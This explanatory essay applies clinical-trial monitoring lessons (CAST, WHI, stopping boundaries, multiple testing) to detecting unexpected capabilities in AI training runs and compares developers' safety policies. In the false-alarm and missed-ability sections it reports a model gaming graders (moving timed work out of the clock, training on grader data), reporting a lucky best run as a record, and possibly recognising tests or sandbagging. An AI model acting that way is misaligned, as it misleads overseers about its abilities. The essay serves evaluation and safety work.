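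A small trial of vesnarinone in heart failure found an unexpected survival benefit, with 13 deaths among patients taking 60 mg a day and 33 among those on placebo. There was already reason to doubt the drug, because the same trial had dropped its 120 mg dose after 16 deaths against 6 on placebo. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), who reviewed trials in which harmful trends emerged, describe how enthusiastic patients and cardiologists quickly filled a much larger trial, VEST, which found that the 60 mg dose increased deaths.

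| Drug | Surprise in the first trial | Result of the larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Carvedilol | 65% lower risk of death | 35% lower |
| Losartan | 46% lower than on captopril | 13% higher, not significant |
| Amlodipine | 46% lower in one subgroup | 9% higher, not significant |
| Vesnarinone (60 mg) | 13 deaths, against 33 on placebo | 292 deaths, against 242 on placebo |

We should expect a pattern like this, in which one finding in four held up. Dramatic claims often come from small studies and, like the results of trials that stop early, usually shrink or disappear as more data come in. Pocock (2015), in *Statistical controversies in reporting*, calls this "regression to the truth". One in four is not a reliable estimate of how often such findings hold up, though, because people are more likely to retell the reversals.

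The chance that an unplanned finding is real depends on its p-value and on how plausible it was beforehand, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose investigators look at 1,000 unplanned outcomes, that the drug truly helps with 50 of them, and that a trial has a 50% chance of detecting each real benefit at the usual 5% level. They will find about 25 real benefits. Of the 950 outcomes on which the drug does nothing, 2.5%, or about 24, will show a significant benefit by chance, so roughly half of the apparent benefits are false. If the investigators require p below 0.001, they will find only about five real benefits, but an average of only 0.5 false ones.

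By that reasoning, both carvedilol and amlodipine should probably have worked. The difference may be that a benefit from amlodipine in only one kind of patient was much less plausible to begin with. Earlier trials had shown that beta-blockers helped patients with heart failure, whereas earlier drugs in amlodipine's class had made such patients worse.

The losartan and amlodipine trials support treating an unplanned benefit as a hypothesis and testing it in new patients, with that benefit as the primary outcome. Patients may die during the wait for a second trial. The carvedilol trials suggest a partial answer, which is to run the new trial in patients for whom the benefit is still in real doubt. An AI developer can follow the same rule more easily, by writing new tasks for the unexpected ability and running them on the same checkpoint.

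### When a drug meant to save lives kills people

Doctors can recognise some unexpected harms from a single case. The FDA gives the example of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction. But if a few elderly patients in a trial have heart attacks, the committee can't tell from the individual cases whether the drug was responsible, so it has to compare the rates in the treatment and control groups. AI developers see both kinds of evidence. If a model breaks into another company's computers, that one incident shows it has the ability. A slightly higher success rate on chemistry questions means little without a comparison.

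The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of harm that only a comparison could reveal. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats die at about four times the rate of other survivors. During the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats very effectively. Most assumed that suppressing the beats would save lives, though no trial had shown it. CAST was meant to confirm this for these two drugs and a third, moricizine, in 4,400 patients.

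DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the monitoring board began its work before the first patient enrolled. The investigators had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. In March 1987 the board made the standard for benefit stricter and added a boundary for harm at the same level, though members didn't expect to need it. The board called this boundary advisory, so that members could act before the results crossed it or wait until afterwards.

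In September 1988 the board saw its first results, from 1,147 patients, with 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. The tables labelled the groups only X and Y, and the members chose not to find out which was which. The 22 deaths were about 5% of the number expected in the trial, so the board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

Those figures had crossed the advisory boundary for harm, but some clinics had been slow to report deaths. Once their reports came in, the count for the same date was 22 to 10. By the rough formula used earlier (the gap divided by the square root of the total), z fell from 3.4 to 2.1, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would soon have had to explain why its evidence had become so much weaker.

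By late January 1989 the gap in deaths between the drug and placebo groups had widened again, and the centre handling the data alerted the sponsor. The board held a conference call on 2 March and learned that most of the deaths were among patients taking the drugs. It asked staff to confirm that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and to check every clinic for unreported deaths. When the board met in April, the checks had confirmed the result. Among patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, 33 of them suddenly, compared with 22 on placebo, 9 of them suddenly. The board recommended dropping both drugs. Too few patients had taken moricizine to judge it, so that part of the trial continued.

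CAST complicates the principle that harm needs less proof than benefit. Its board used the same standard for both, and DeMets and Friedman give a good reason for waiting until the evidence was convincing. Many doctors outside the trial were already prescribing these drugs and believed in them. If the trial had stopped on weak evidence, they might have gone on prescribing, and more patients would have died. But each month of waiting exposed people in the trial to the drugs. DeMets and Friedman don't offer a formula for weighing these risks and say the decision depended largely on the board's judgement.

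How much proof a committee needs to stop a trial depends partly on what will happen afterward. If the drug is new, patients don't get it, but if it is already popular, the committee has to persuade people to give it up. An AI model still in training is like the new drug because no customer relies on it yet, so a developer needs less evidence to hold it back than to withdraw it later.

The final count in CAST was 63 deaths or cardiac arrests on the two drugs and 26 on placebo. Regulators added a prominent warning to flecainide for people like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that the warning was justified but that doctors overgeneralised it, avoiding the drug in many other heart conditions that CAST had never studied.

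### A boundary for death from any cause

A similar case arose in 2006 with torcetrapib, which Pfizer had developed to raise HDL, or "good" cholesterol, on the theory that people with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. The ILLUMINATE trial gave about 15,000 high-risk patients either torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug or the standard drug alone. Its primary outcome was a combination of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

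The trial's committee also had a boundary for death from any cause, set at a p-value of 0.01. In December 2006 the deaths crossed that boundary, with 82 on torcetrapib and 51 without it. The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the drug's development immediately. In the full results, published the next year, there were 93 deaths against 59, and torcetrapib had also increased heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The drug had raised HDL by 72%, as intended, but also raised blood pressure.

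In both trials, the drug had the intended effect on an outcome that was easy to measure, but patients died from another of its effects. A stopping boundary for death from any cause is useful because the committee doesn't need to guess the mechanism in advance. Capability testing has no equivalent measure. A developer can count how many dangerous tasks a model completes, but only among the tasks someone thought to include.

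### Weighing several outcomes at once

A hormone trial in the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) gave 16,608 women past menopause either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The investigators hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease and feared they would cause breast cancer, so they set a stopping boundary for each. They also expected fewer broken hips and knew that other effects might be helpful or harmful.

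A global index, defined before the results came in, was used to judge the overall balance of benefit and harm. For each woman, it recorded the first of these events: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast cancer, cancer of the womb lining, bowel cancer, a broken hip, or death from another cause. If the hormones did more good than harm, fewer of the women taking them would have one of these events than of the women not taking them.

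By late 1999 the monitoring board could see a small rise in heart attacks, strokes and clots, though no results had crossed a stopping boundary. It had the investigators inform the participants in 2000 and again in 2001. In May 2002 the breast cancer results crossed their boundary and the global index also pointed towards harm, so the board recommended stopping the trial about three years early.

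For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more lung clots and 8 more breast cancers than on placebo, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer broken hips. On the global index, the hormones raised the risk by 15%. The board could not have decided what to do from any one of these figures. The index helped, but it gives a broken hip the same weight as a stroke, and many women would not. The participants were 63 on average, so the balance may be different for a woman of 50 who wants relief from hot flushes.

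Still, agreeing on a crude weighting beforehand is better than arguing over one afterwards. Once the results are in, anyone who wants the trial to continue can find a reason to give the broken hips more weight. An AI developer who has just found a skill that is both lucrative and dangerous will find it just as hard to weigh that skill fairly.

### What a committee can do short of stopping

Early signs of harm are often false alarms. In ISIS-1, a trial of the beta-blocker atenolol after a heart attack, the committee saw more early deaths among patients on the drug, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.05). It let the trial continue, and the drug eventually cut deaths by 15% among 16,000 patients. DeMets and colleagues say that such complete reversals are uncommon, but a committee that could only stop or continue would sometimes abandon a good treatment.

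The FDA's 2024 draft therefore sets out several intermediate responses:

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change who can join | The harm is concentrated in one group | PACK (ketanserin) |
| Change the dose or schedule, or drop an arm | One dose or drug seems to be causing the harm | CAST; the first vesnarinone trial |
| Inform participants, and perhaps ask for their consent again | The risk is new, but some people may reasonably accept it | HERS; WHI |
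| Suspend enrolment or treatment | The committee needs to resolve a specific uncertainty | None among these trials |
| Consult data from related trials | The trial's own data can't settle the question | Ezetimibe; CARET |

PACK tested ketanserin in 3,899 people with poor circulation in their legs. Among patients taking potassium-lowering diuretics, 35 died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo. The other patients showed no such trend, so the committee stopped the trial only for those on the diuretics. This was a subgroup finding, like the one that misled the PRAISE investigators, but acting on it was still reasonable. Stopping deprived those patients only of an unproven treatment, whereas continuing would have killed some of them if the finding was true.

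The HERS trial tested hormones in about 2,700 women who already had heart disease. After a year, the women on hormones had 1.8 times the risk of further heart trouble, but by the end of the trial the risk was the same in both groups. Meanwhile the rate of blood clots, a secondary outcome, crossed its boundary for harm. According to *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, the board kept the trial going but advised the investigators to warn all participants, change the protocol to reduce the risk of clots, and publish the clot data immediately. Participants and other women taking the same hormones could then learn of the danger before the main result came out.

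Data from related trials can strengthen or weaken a suspicion of unexpected harm. In a trial of people with a narrowed heart valve, 105 patients taking a combination of ezetimibe and a statin developed cancer, compared with 70 on placebo. Earlier evidence on statins was reassuring, so ezetimibe was the suspected cause. Two much larger trials of ezetimibe were still running, and their combined interim cancer figures were published, which was unusual. These showed 313 new cancers on ezetimibe and 329 without it. But there were more cancer deaths on ezetimibe (97 against 72, p = 0.07), so the interim evidence wasn't entirely reassuring. Pocock reports that the final results of both trials supported the view that ezetimibe doesn't cause cancer.

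CARET tested whether beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, could prevent lung cancer in smokers and asbestos workers. Instead, the people taking it had 28% more lung cancer. That didn't meet the trial's criteria for stopping, but a Finnish trial in smokers had just found more lung cancer deaths on beta-carotene, a result many scientists had refused to believe. Together, the two results were convincing, and the committee recommended ending treatment 21 months early. A committee can reasonably require less proof from its own trial when it also has evidence from a second, independent source.

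A sponsor may have to report a suspected harm to regulators long before there is enough evidence to stop a trial. *How to Run DMC?* (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, 2024) points out that the FDA draft allows for a lower threshold for reporting a serious risk than for ending or substantially changing a trial. The sponsor can therefore report the risk while the committee, which can also see the benefits, recommends continuing. Separating the two decisions removes one reason to stay silent, since reporting a worrying result doesn't mean demanding that the trial stop.

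### Why the committee should not redesign the trial

Some of these responses change the trial's protocol, but under the FDA draft, committee charters should also rule out redesigning a trial after seeing results by treatment group. A committee may recommend changes that protect patients, such as excluding people who are in danger, but it should not suggest changes to what the trial can prove, such as choosing a new primary outcome because the old one is going badly.

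Suppose a trial tracks five unrelated outcomes and the drug affects none of them. Halfway through, the committee makes the best-looking outcome the primary one. At the end, the investigators test it as though they had chosen it from the start. This raises the chance of a false claim of benefit from the intended 2.5% to about 9%, because the first half of the data both helped to pick the outcome and counted as evidence for it. The committee could do this in good faith, and readers of the final report would be unable to tell that the outcome was chosen partway through.

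Choosing a new subgroup or a new definition of success creates the same problem, which should be familiar to AI developers. If a checkpoint scores just above a capability threshold, someone will probably notice a flaw in the test and propose a better one. The flaw may well be real, but nobody looks as hard for flaws when the model scores comfortably below the threshold.

Changing a trial's design can also reveal its interim results. If a committee suddenly asks for twice as many patients, the sponsor can guess that the benefit is smaller than hoped. For this reason, the FDA wants any changes prompted by outside evidence, such as the results of a related trial, to come from the sponsor or steering committee, who haven't seen the trial's own results. Changes planned in the protocol are also acceptable, and the committee can recommend making them. The FDA discourages other changes that interim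 results may have influenced, unless the sponsor has discussed them with the agency first. But if participants are in immediate danger, the sponsor should act at once.

CAST shows the kind of redesign a strict ban might prevent. After dropping encainide and flecainide in 1989, the monitoring board itself recommended a redesign for moricizine, which the investigators carried out as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the new protocol targeted patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, partly by enrolling them within 90 days of their heart attack. The more important change was to the run-in, a short initial period when doctors checked whether the drug suppressed a patient's extra beats. In the original trial, everyone took an active drug during the run-in, and more of them seemed to die than expected, but there was no placebo group to compare them with.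 In CAST-II, the investigators randomly assigned patients to moricizine or a placebo during the two-week run-in as well.

This redesign was easier to justify than switching to a more favorable outcome measure, because it added a comparison that could expose harm and used new data to make that comparison. By April 1991, there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo during the run-in. The advisory boundary hadn't been crossed, and the board voted to continue for another three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%. The board recommended stopping. The final count was 17 to 3. The original design would have had no placebo group in this part of the trial.

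## How an unexpected capability is detected during training

The staff overseeing a training run detect an unexpected capability by comparing the model's test results with a forecast they recorded beforehand. They need the forecast because they have no control group, unlike a committee monitoring a drug trial, which can compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The forecast needs a range as well as a single number. A score of 47% on a hacking test is alarming if the forecast was 20 to 30%, but unremarkable if it was 20 to 60%.

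### Forecasting a model from smaller ones

Developers usually start with models that are cheap to train. They train a series of small ones with increasing amounts of computing power, C, and record the loss, L, of each. The loss tends to follow a power law,

L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that staff estimate from the small models. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, so they can extend it to the large model they plan to train. If b is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%.

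Loss does not directly measure dangerous capabilities, so staff also need to estimate from it what share of hacking or chemistry tasks the model will complete. This second step is much less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of leading developers, calls the science of capability prediction "nascent" and says that extrapolating a model's final abilities from early checkpoints is hard. It adds that nobody can yet reliably predict what a gain on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) will mean in the real world.

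Earlier forecasting methods mostly gave a single predicted score. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a prediction interval, the range in which a new model's score should fall with a stated probability. The method assumes that each family of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 2, has an unobserved underlying ability, which it estimates from the scores of models already tested. It then draws many plausible values for the unknown quantities and calculates the resulting spread of scores for an untested model. A forecaster could use the scores of Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to predict a larger one's score on a broad multiple-choice exam.

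An interval of this kind depends on the large model resembling the smaller ones in the series. If the developer changes the training method partway through the series, the interval will probably be too narrow, and the new method often produces the unexpected capability.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI in the United States, would require a company to forecast how a model's abilities will progress and give those estimates to a regulator before it could begin training. Further estimates at checkpoints would show how predictable the run was. Forecasting seems sensible even without a regulator, because the errors in a developer's past forecasts show how wide its next interval should be.

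### A trend, and a model above it

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a public example of a trend with an interval around it. It combines many benchmarks into one number per model using item response theory, a technique from exam design that places models and tests on the same scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability A taking a test of difficulty D has an expected score of

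1 / (1 + e^−(A − D))

so it scores 50% when the two are equal. The units are arbitrary. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that scores for older models can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the scale.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-holder's score accounts for uncertainty in the trend line and for how far models usually fall from it.

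Epoch's published scores allow a rough check of how well such a trend predicts later scores. A straight line through the scores of the first six record-holding reasoning models, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025, predicts 162.1 for Claude Fable 5 ten months later, and the actual score was 162.5. Across all seven record-holders after GPT-5, the largest miss was 2.3 points, or about two months of progress. The check slightly overstates the trend's accuracy because it uses scores that Epoch calculated in September 2026 rather than those available at the time.

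The trend before reasoning models was much slower, at about 6 points a year. Extending it to June 2026 would have given an expected score of about 144, some 18 points too low. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, would not have revealed the change, because its score of 136.6 was just inside the old trend's interval, which ended at 137.7. The full o1 model, three months later, scored 3.5 points above the interval. So trends can be very accurate for a year or two and then fail when someone invents a new way to train or use models, and the first model of the new kind may still fit the old trend.

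Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a recent model above the trend. Epoch AI gave it a score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November. The September forecast for that date was about 168, with an interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge. By chance alone, one record-holder in twenty should score above that edge, or about one every three years at the recent rate of a new record every seven or eight weeks.

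The scale may also have changed. The same newsletter scored the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169, but Lee's earlier Epoch analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had scored it at 166. If a refit raised all the top models by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, well inside the interval. The result justifies a close look at Fable 5.2 but is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

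A single index can also hide a jump in one field by averaging it with the others. Lee's scores for Astra differed by field, at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A developer worried about cyberattacks therefore needs a separate forecast for cyber ability.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes private benchmarks. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, the recent trend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where staff placed the bend. Staff also refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. Any developer with a similar alarm could run the same check, because staff can learn very little about a new model from an alarm that would have gone off for each of the last six.

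### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Forecasts from small models would be little use if abilities appeared without warning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks, such as arithmetic with long numbers and unscrambling words, on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly.

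Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the way researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument. A measure such as exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, while the probability the model gives to each correct piece of the answer often improves smoothly. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which have to be right, and the model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others:

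| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily in the left-hand column seems to make no progress in the right-hand column for a long time and then to improve rapidly.

Some jumps are probably real, however. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* cites studies in which jumps persisted under smooth measures. It also describes work by Olsson and colleagues on 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text in a document to predict what came next, after about 2.5 to 5 billion fragments of training text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in very small models.

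Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. Researchers have used it for a sudden jump in a score, but also, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained. An ability can easily fit one definition without fitting the other. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) attributes a third meaning to Wei's team, in which an ability is emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. The third definition is the most useful for a developer, who cares more about whether anyone predicted the ability than about the shape of the curve.

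Schaeffer's team were right that many apparent jumps depend on the scoring, though later work suggests that not all of them do. Even a jump that comes from the scoring can be dangerous, because an attacker who needs ten steps to work gains nothing from a model that manages nine. The right-hand column therefore measures harm, while the left-hand column is the better basis for forecasts. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that tests might give earlier warning if they give partial credit or split a hard task into its component skills.

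Staff could also watch the pretraining loss, as the developmental review proposed. This would work only for an ability that earlier models have had, because nobody knows the loss at which a completely new one would appear.

### False alarms

A model may score above the forecast because it memorized test questions and answers that leaked into its training data, not because it gained a new ability. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score holds up. Leaks can ruin even a popular benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

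The second reason in the same announcement was that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Faulty graders can therefore exaggerate an ability by accepting wrong answers, which raises a false alarm, or hide one by rejecting right answers, which may prevent a real alarm.

Reward hacking is harder to catch, because the model looks for weaknesses in the grader. Anthropic found two new hacks when it tested Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. In one test, the model had to speed up a language model's training. It moved the real work into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the clock measured only a quick lookup. In another, it found the data that the grader would use to judge its forecasts and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic caught both hacks and excluded those attempts because it checks every transcript for cheating and technical faults.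 People also reviewed every top-scoring attempt. A developer that looked only at the scores would have mistaken both hacks for large improvements.

Even when nobody cheats, luck can produce a false alarm if a developer tests repeatedly and reports only the best result, such as the highest score from ten checkpoints. Mythos Preview made this mistake after speeding up a program. It ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median was about 7.58. Anthropic put the record about two standard deviations from the norm. If all 160 runs had been identical, chance alone would have produced three or four results that fast.

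People also tend to overrate a model's work at first. In the early weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When colleagues followed up each claim, they found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported.

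Even a genuine high benchmark score may be weak evidence of how well a model does practical work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office and that none, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it sets for employees. Staff should first treat a surprising score as evidence about the benchmark, then find out what else the model can do.

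### Missed abilities

Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason evaluators miss an ability. Anthropic found a bug in its evaluations that limited models to 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) at a time, even models that could handle a million. It retested an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, without the limit and updated the model's scores, but its conclusions about the model didn't change.

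Time limits have a similar effect. External testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers treated the result as a minimum because the model had so little time to run experiments.

The ten-step task shows how much elicitation can matter. If better tools raise the success rate on each step from 90% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 35% to 60% with no further training. People outside the company may find those tools months after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing for better techniques when interpreting a low score, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

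Saturated tests, on which models already score close to the maximum, also miss abilities, because further gains barely raise the score. Under the formula used for the capabilities index, one extra unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a test that matches its level, but only from 95% to 98% on a test three units too easy for it. Staff could easily mistake the smaller increase for noise. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so its estimate of the model's overall ability was unusually uncertain.

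A pass mark can likewise stop giving staff useful information once every new model far exceeds it. Anthropic equates a fourfold training speed-up on one of its tests with four to eight hours of skilled human work. Opus 4.5 achieved a speed-up of about 17-fold, Opus 4.6 34-fold and Mythos Preview 52-fold.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score can be falsely reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an unexpectedly low score may warrant more thorough testing, just as a high one does, since the test may be broken or the model may be holding back. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can check for this more directly. Anthropic's staff looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognised tests without saying so, and tried suppressing the internal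 patterns associated with that recognition. If a model scores higher on a dangerous task when those patterns are suppressed, its ordinary score understated its capability.

No statistical method can detect an ability for which there is no test. Broad exams help a little, because they sometimes pick up jumps in ability that specialised tests miss. Measuring how well the model predicts text from particular fields also helps a little, and staff can do this long before the model can answer questions. But some new abilities hardly show up in scores of any kind. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that a model that can operate a computer might need a separate assessment even if it does worse than its predecessors on standard tests. Staff are most likely to notice such an ability while using the model or reading its transcripts, so a developer needs to give them an easy way to report it.

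### Forty evaluations at ten checkpoints

Suppose a developer runs 40 evaluations at each of 10 checkpoints and flags every score outside its 95% prediction interval. Even if the forecasts are sound and the model develops as expected, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so staff should expect about 20 false alarms from the 400 tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 5%, the developer would flag a score only if its p-value were below 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125. That requires a z-score of 3.84 instead of 1.96.

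The correction works however the tests are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they resemble one another, as tests of neighbouring checkpoints of the same model usually do. Staff give these checkpoints the same questions, and a leaked answer or faulty grader affects all of them. Correlation between checkpoints doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it concentrates them in fewer evaluations. The middle row below assumes the same correlation between checkpoints as between interim looks in a trial, where ten looks give a 19% chance of a false finding. All three rows assume that the 40 evaluations are independent.

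| Checkpoints | Average number of false alarms | Evaluations with at least one | Chance of no false alarm at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 16 | 1 in 800 million |
| Correlated as in a trial | 20 | 8 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Identical | 20 | 2 | 13% |

If the checkpoints were identical, there would be only 40 tests, and a cutoff of 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 would be enough. The right cutoff for a real run is somewhere between the two. For the same reason, ten alarms in a row on the same evaluation are not ten confirmations, since they may all come from one bad question set.

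A strict cutoff makes staff miss real changes. The next table gives the chance that a single test flags a real jump, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance error in the score):

| True size of the jump | Cutoff 0.05 | Cutoff 0.00125 | Cutoff 0.000125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 52% | 11% | 3% |
| 3 standard errors | 85% | 41% | 20% |
| 4 standard errors | 98% | 78% | 56% |
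| 5 standard errors | Almost 100% | 96% | 88% |

On a test with 200 tasks and a forecast of 30%, the standard error is about three percentage points. A model that can really do 40% of the tasks would therefore score, on average, about three standard errors above the forecast. With the Bonferroni cutoff, a single test would miss it four times out of five. A strict cutoff for benefit in a drug trial protects future patients from a useless treatment, but here it would spare staff extra work and lead them to overlook a possible danger.

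Staff can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by using one test to decide whether to investigate and a second to decide whether the jump is real. They keep the 5% cutoff for the first test, and if it raises an alarm, they test the same checkpoint again with four times as many tasks, all of them new. The larger test halves the standard error, so a jump of three standard errors becomes one of six. If the second test has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, the chance that both tests give a false alarm is 0.05 × 0.0025 = 0.000125, the same as with Bonferroni. But staff now catch 85% of the real jumps of that size instead of 20%. With about 20 alarms to check, the extra testing comes to a fifth of the original amount.

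This calculation is reliable only if the second test is. Using new tasks corrects for luck on the first set, but not for a grader that consistently makes the same mistake or for a bad forecast. Staff should therefore change the grader as well as the tasks, and read some transcripts.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger fuller testing, and that they may prefer to test too many models because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary assessment. Automated comparisons take days, while detailed expert assessments can take a couple of weeks. It would therefore be wasteful to start an expert assessment for each of 20 alarms before an automatic retest has removed most of them.

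### Where trial statistics stop working

A clinical trial's error rate has a clear meaning because researchers assign patients at random, so they know how often chance alone would produce a given difference between the groups if the drug did nothing. In AI development, staff can calculate the error that comes from testing a model on a limited number of questions. But a large training run normally happens only once, so they can't directly measure how much the score would have changed if they had trained on the same data in a different order.

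The 5% in a prediction interval is an estimate based on earlier models, and often on only a few. Epoch's current trend uses 13. If the forecasting method is wrong, it may be wrong for every evaluation at once. If 30 of the 40 evaluations exceed their forecasts at the same checkpoint, the model is probably better in general than staff expected, rather than surprising in 30 separate ways. Staff should then redo the forecasts and look for the fields that still stand out.

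The lack of a control group also makes it hard to find causes. Anthropic could see that its capability trend had steepened before Mythos Preview, but could not tell why from the trend alone. It interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that earlier AI models had not done much of the work. In a randomised trial, researchers could largely answer this kind of question by comparing the treated group with the control group.

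AI evaluators often think of the right test only after seeing something odd. That test may be the best one available, but its p-value is as unreliable as that of a primary outcome chosen halfway through a clinical trial. The Frontier Model Forum sees value in preregistration, or recording the methods and scoring rules beforehand, but warns that it may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it. This seems to be a reason to allow changes to the plan rather than to skip preregistration. If staff report the scores under both the original and new rules, readers can judge whether the change improved the test or just produced a more convenient result.

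Unlike a drug, a model can also sometimes react to being studied. The equivalent of blinding would be a test that the model can't tell from ordinary use, which gets harder to build as models improve. If a team tests repeatedly and lets the results influence training, for example by picking the checkpoint with the best score or adding practice tasks that resemble the test, the score rises faster than the ability. Developers can reduce this gap by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model.

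AI developers can adopt the fixed schedule of tests used in clinical trials, although the exact error rates don't carry over. If staff decide before the run which checkpoints to test, with which evaluations and how much elicitation, they can't test only when they feel confident or stop as soon as a score looks safe. They can also count their tests, which they need to do to estimate how many alarms to expect by chance. If staff want an extra test because a user has reported something strange, they should run it. A worrying result is reason enough to investigate further, but staff should still run the next scheduled test if the result is reassuring.

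## What developers' written policies require

Once staff confirm that a model can do something unexpected, they can consult the developer's frontier safety policy, its published rules for handling severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has counted twelve such policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they share a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. METR also reports that the policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

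The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely require the company to stop training, although they sound much like the stopping rules in drug trials. The policies are weakest on abilities that nobody listed in advance.

### Three policies compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four capability thresholds. The first is helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the fourth covers automated research and development. For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans are mostly about security, monitoring and safeguards against misuse, and crossing a threshold does not in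 itself stop training.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it decided to continue. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed before. The policy has no timetable for testing during a run. Version 2.0, from 2024, required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of post-training improvements.

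Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled rate would give 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

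Whether the steeper trend that Anthropic saw with Claude Mythos Preview counted as a doubling would have depended on how staff read the graph. Either way, the model would have stayed below the threshold because Anthropic concluded that AI models had not contributed much to the change. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold isn't met if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

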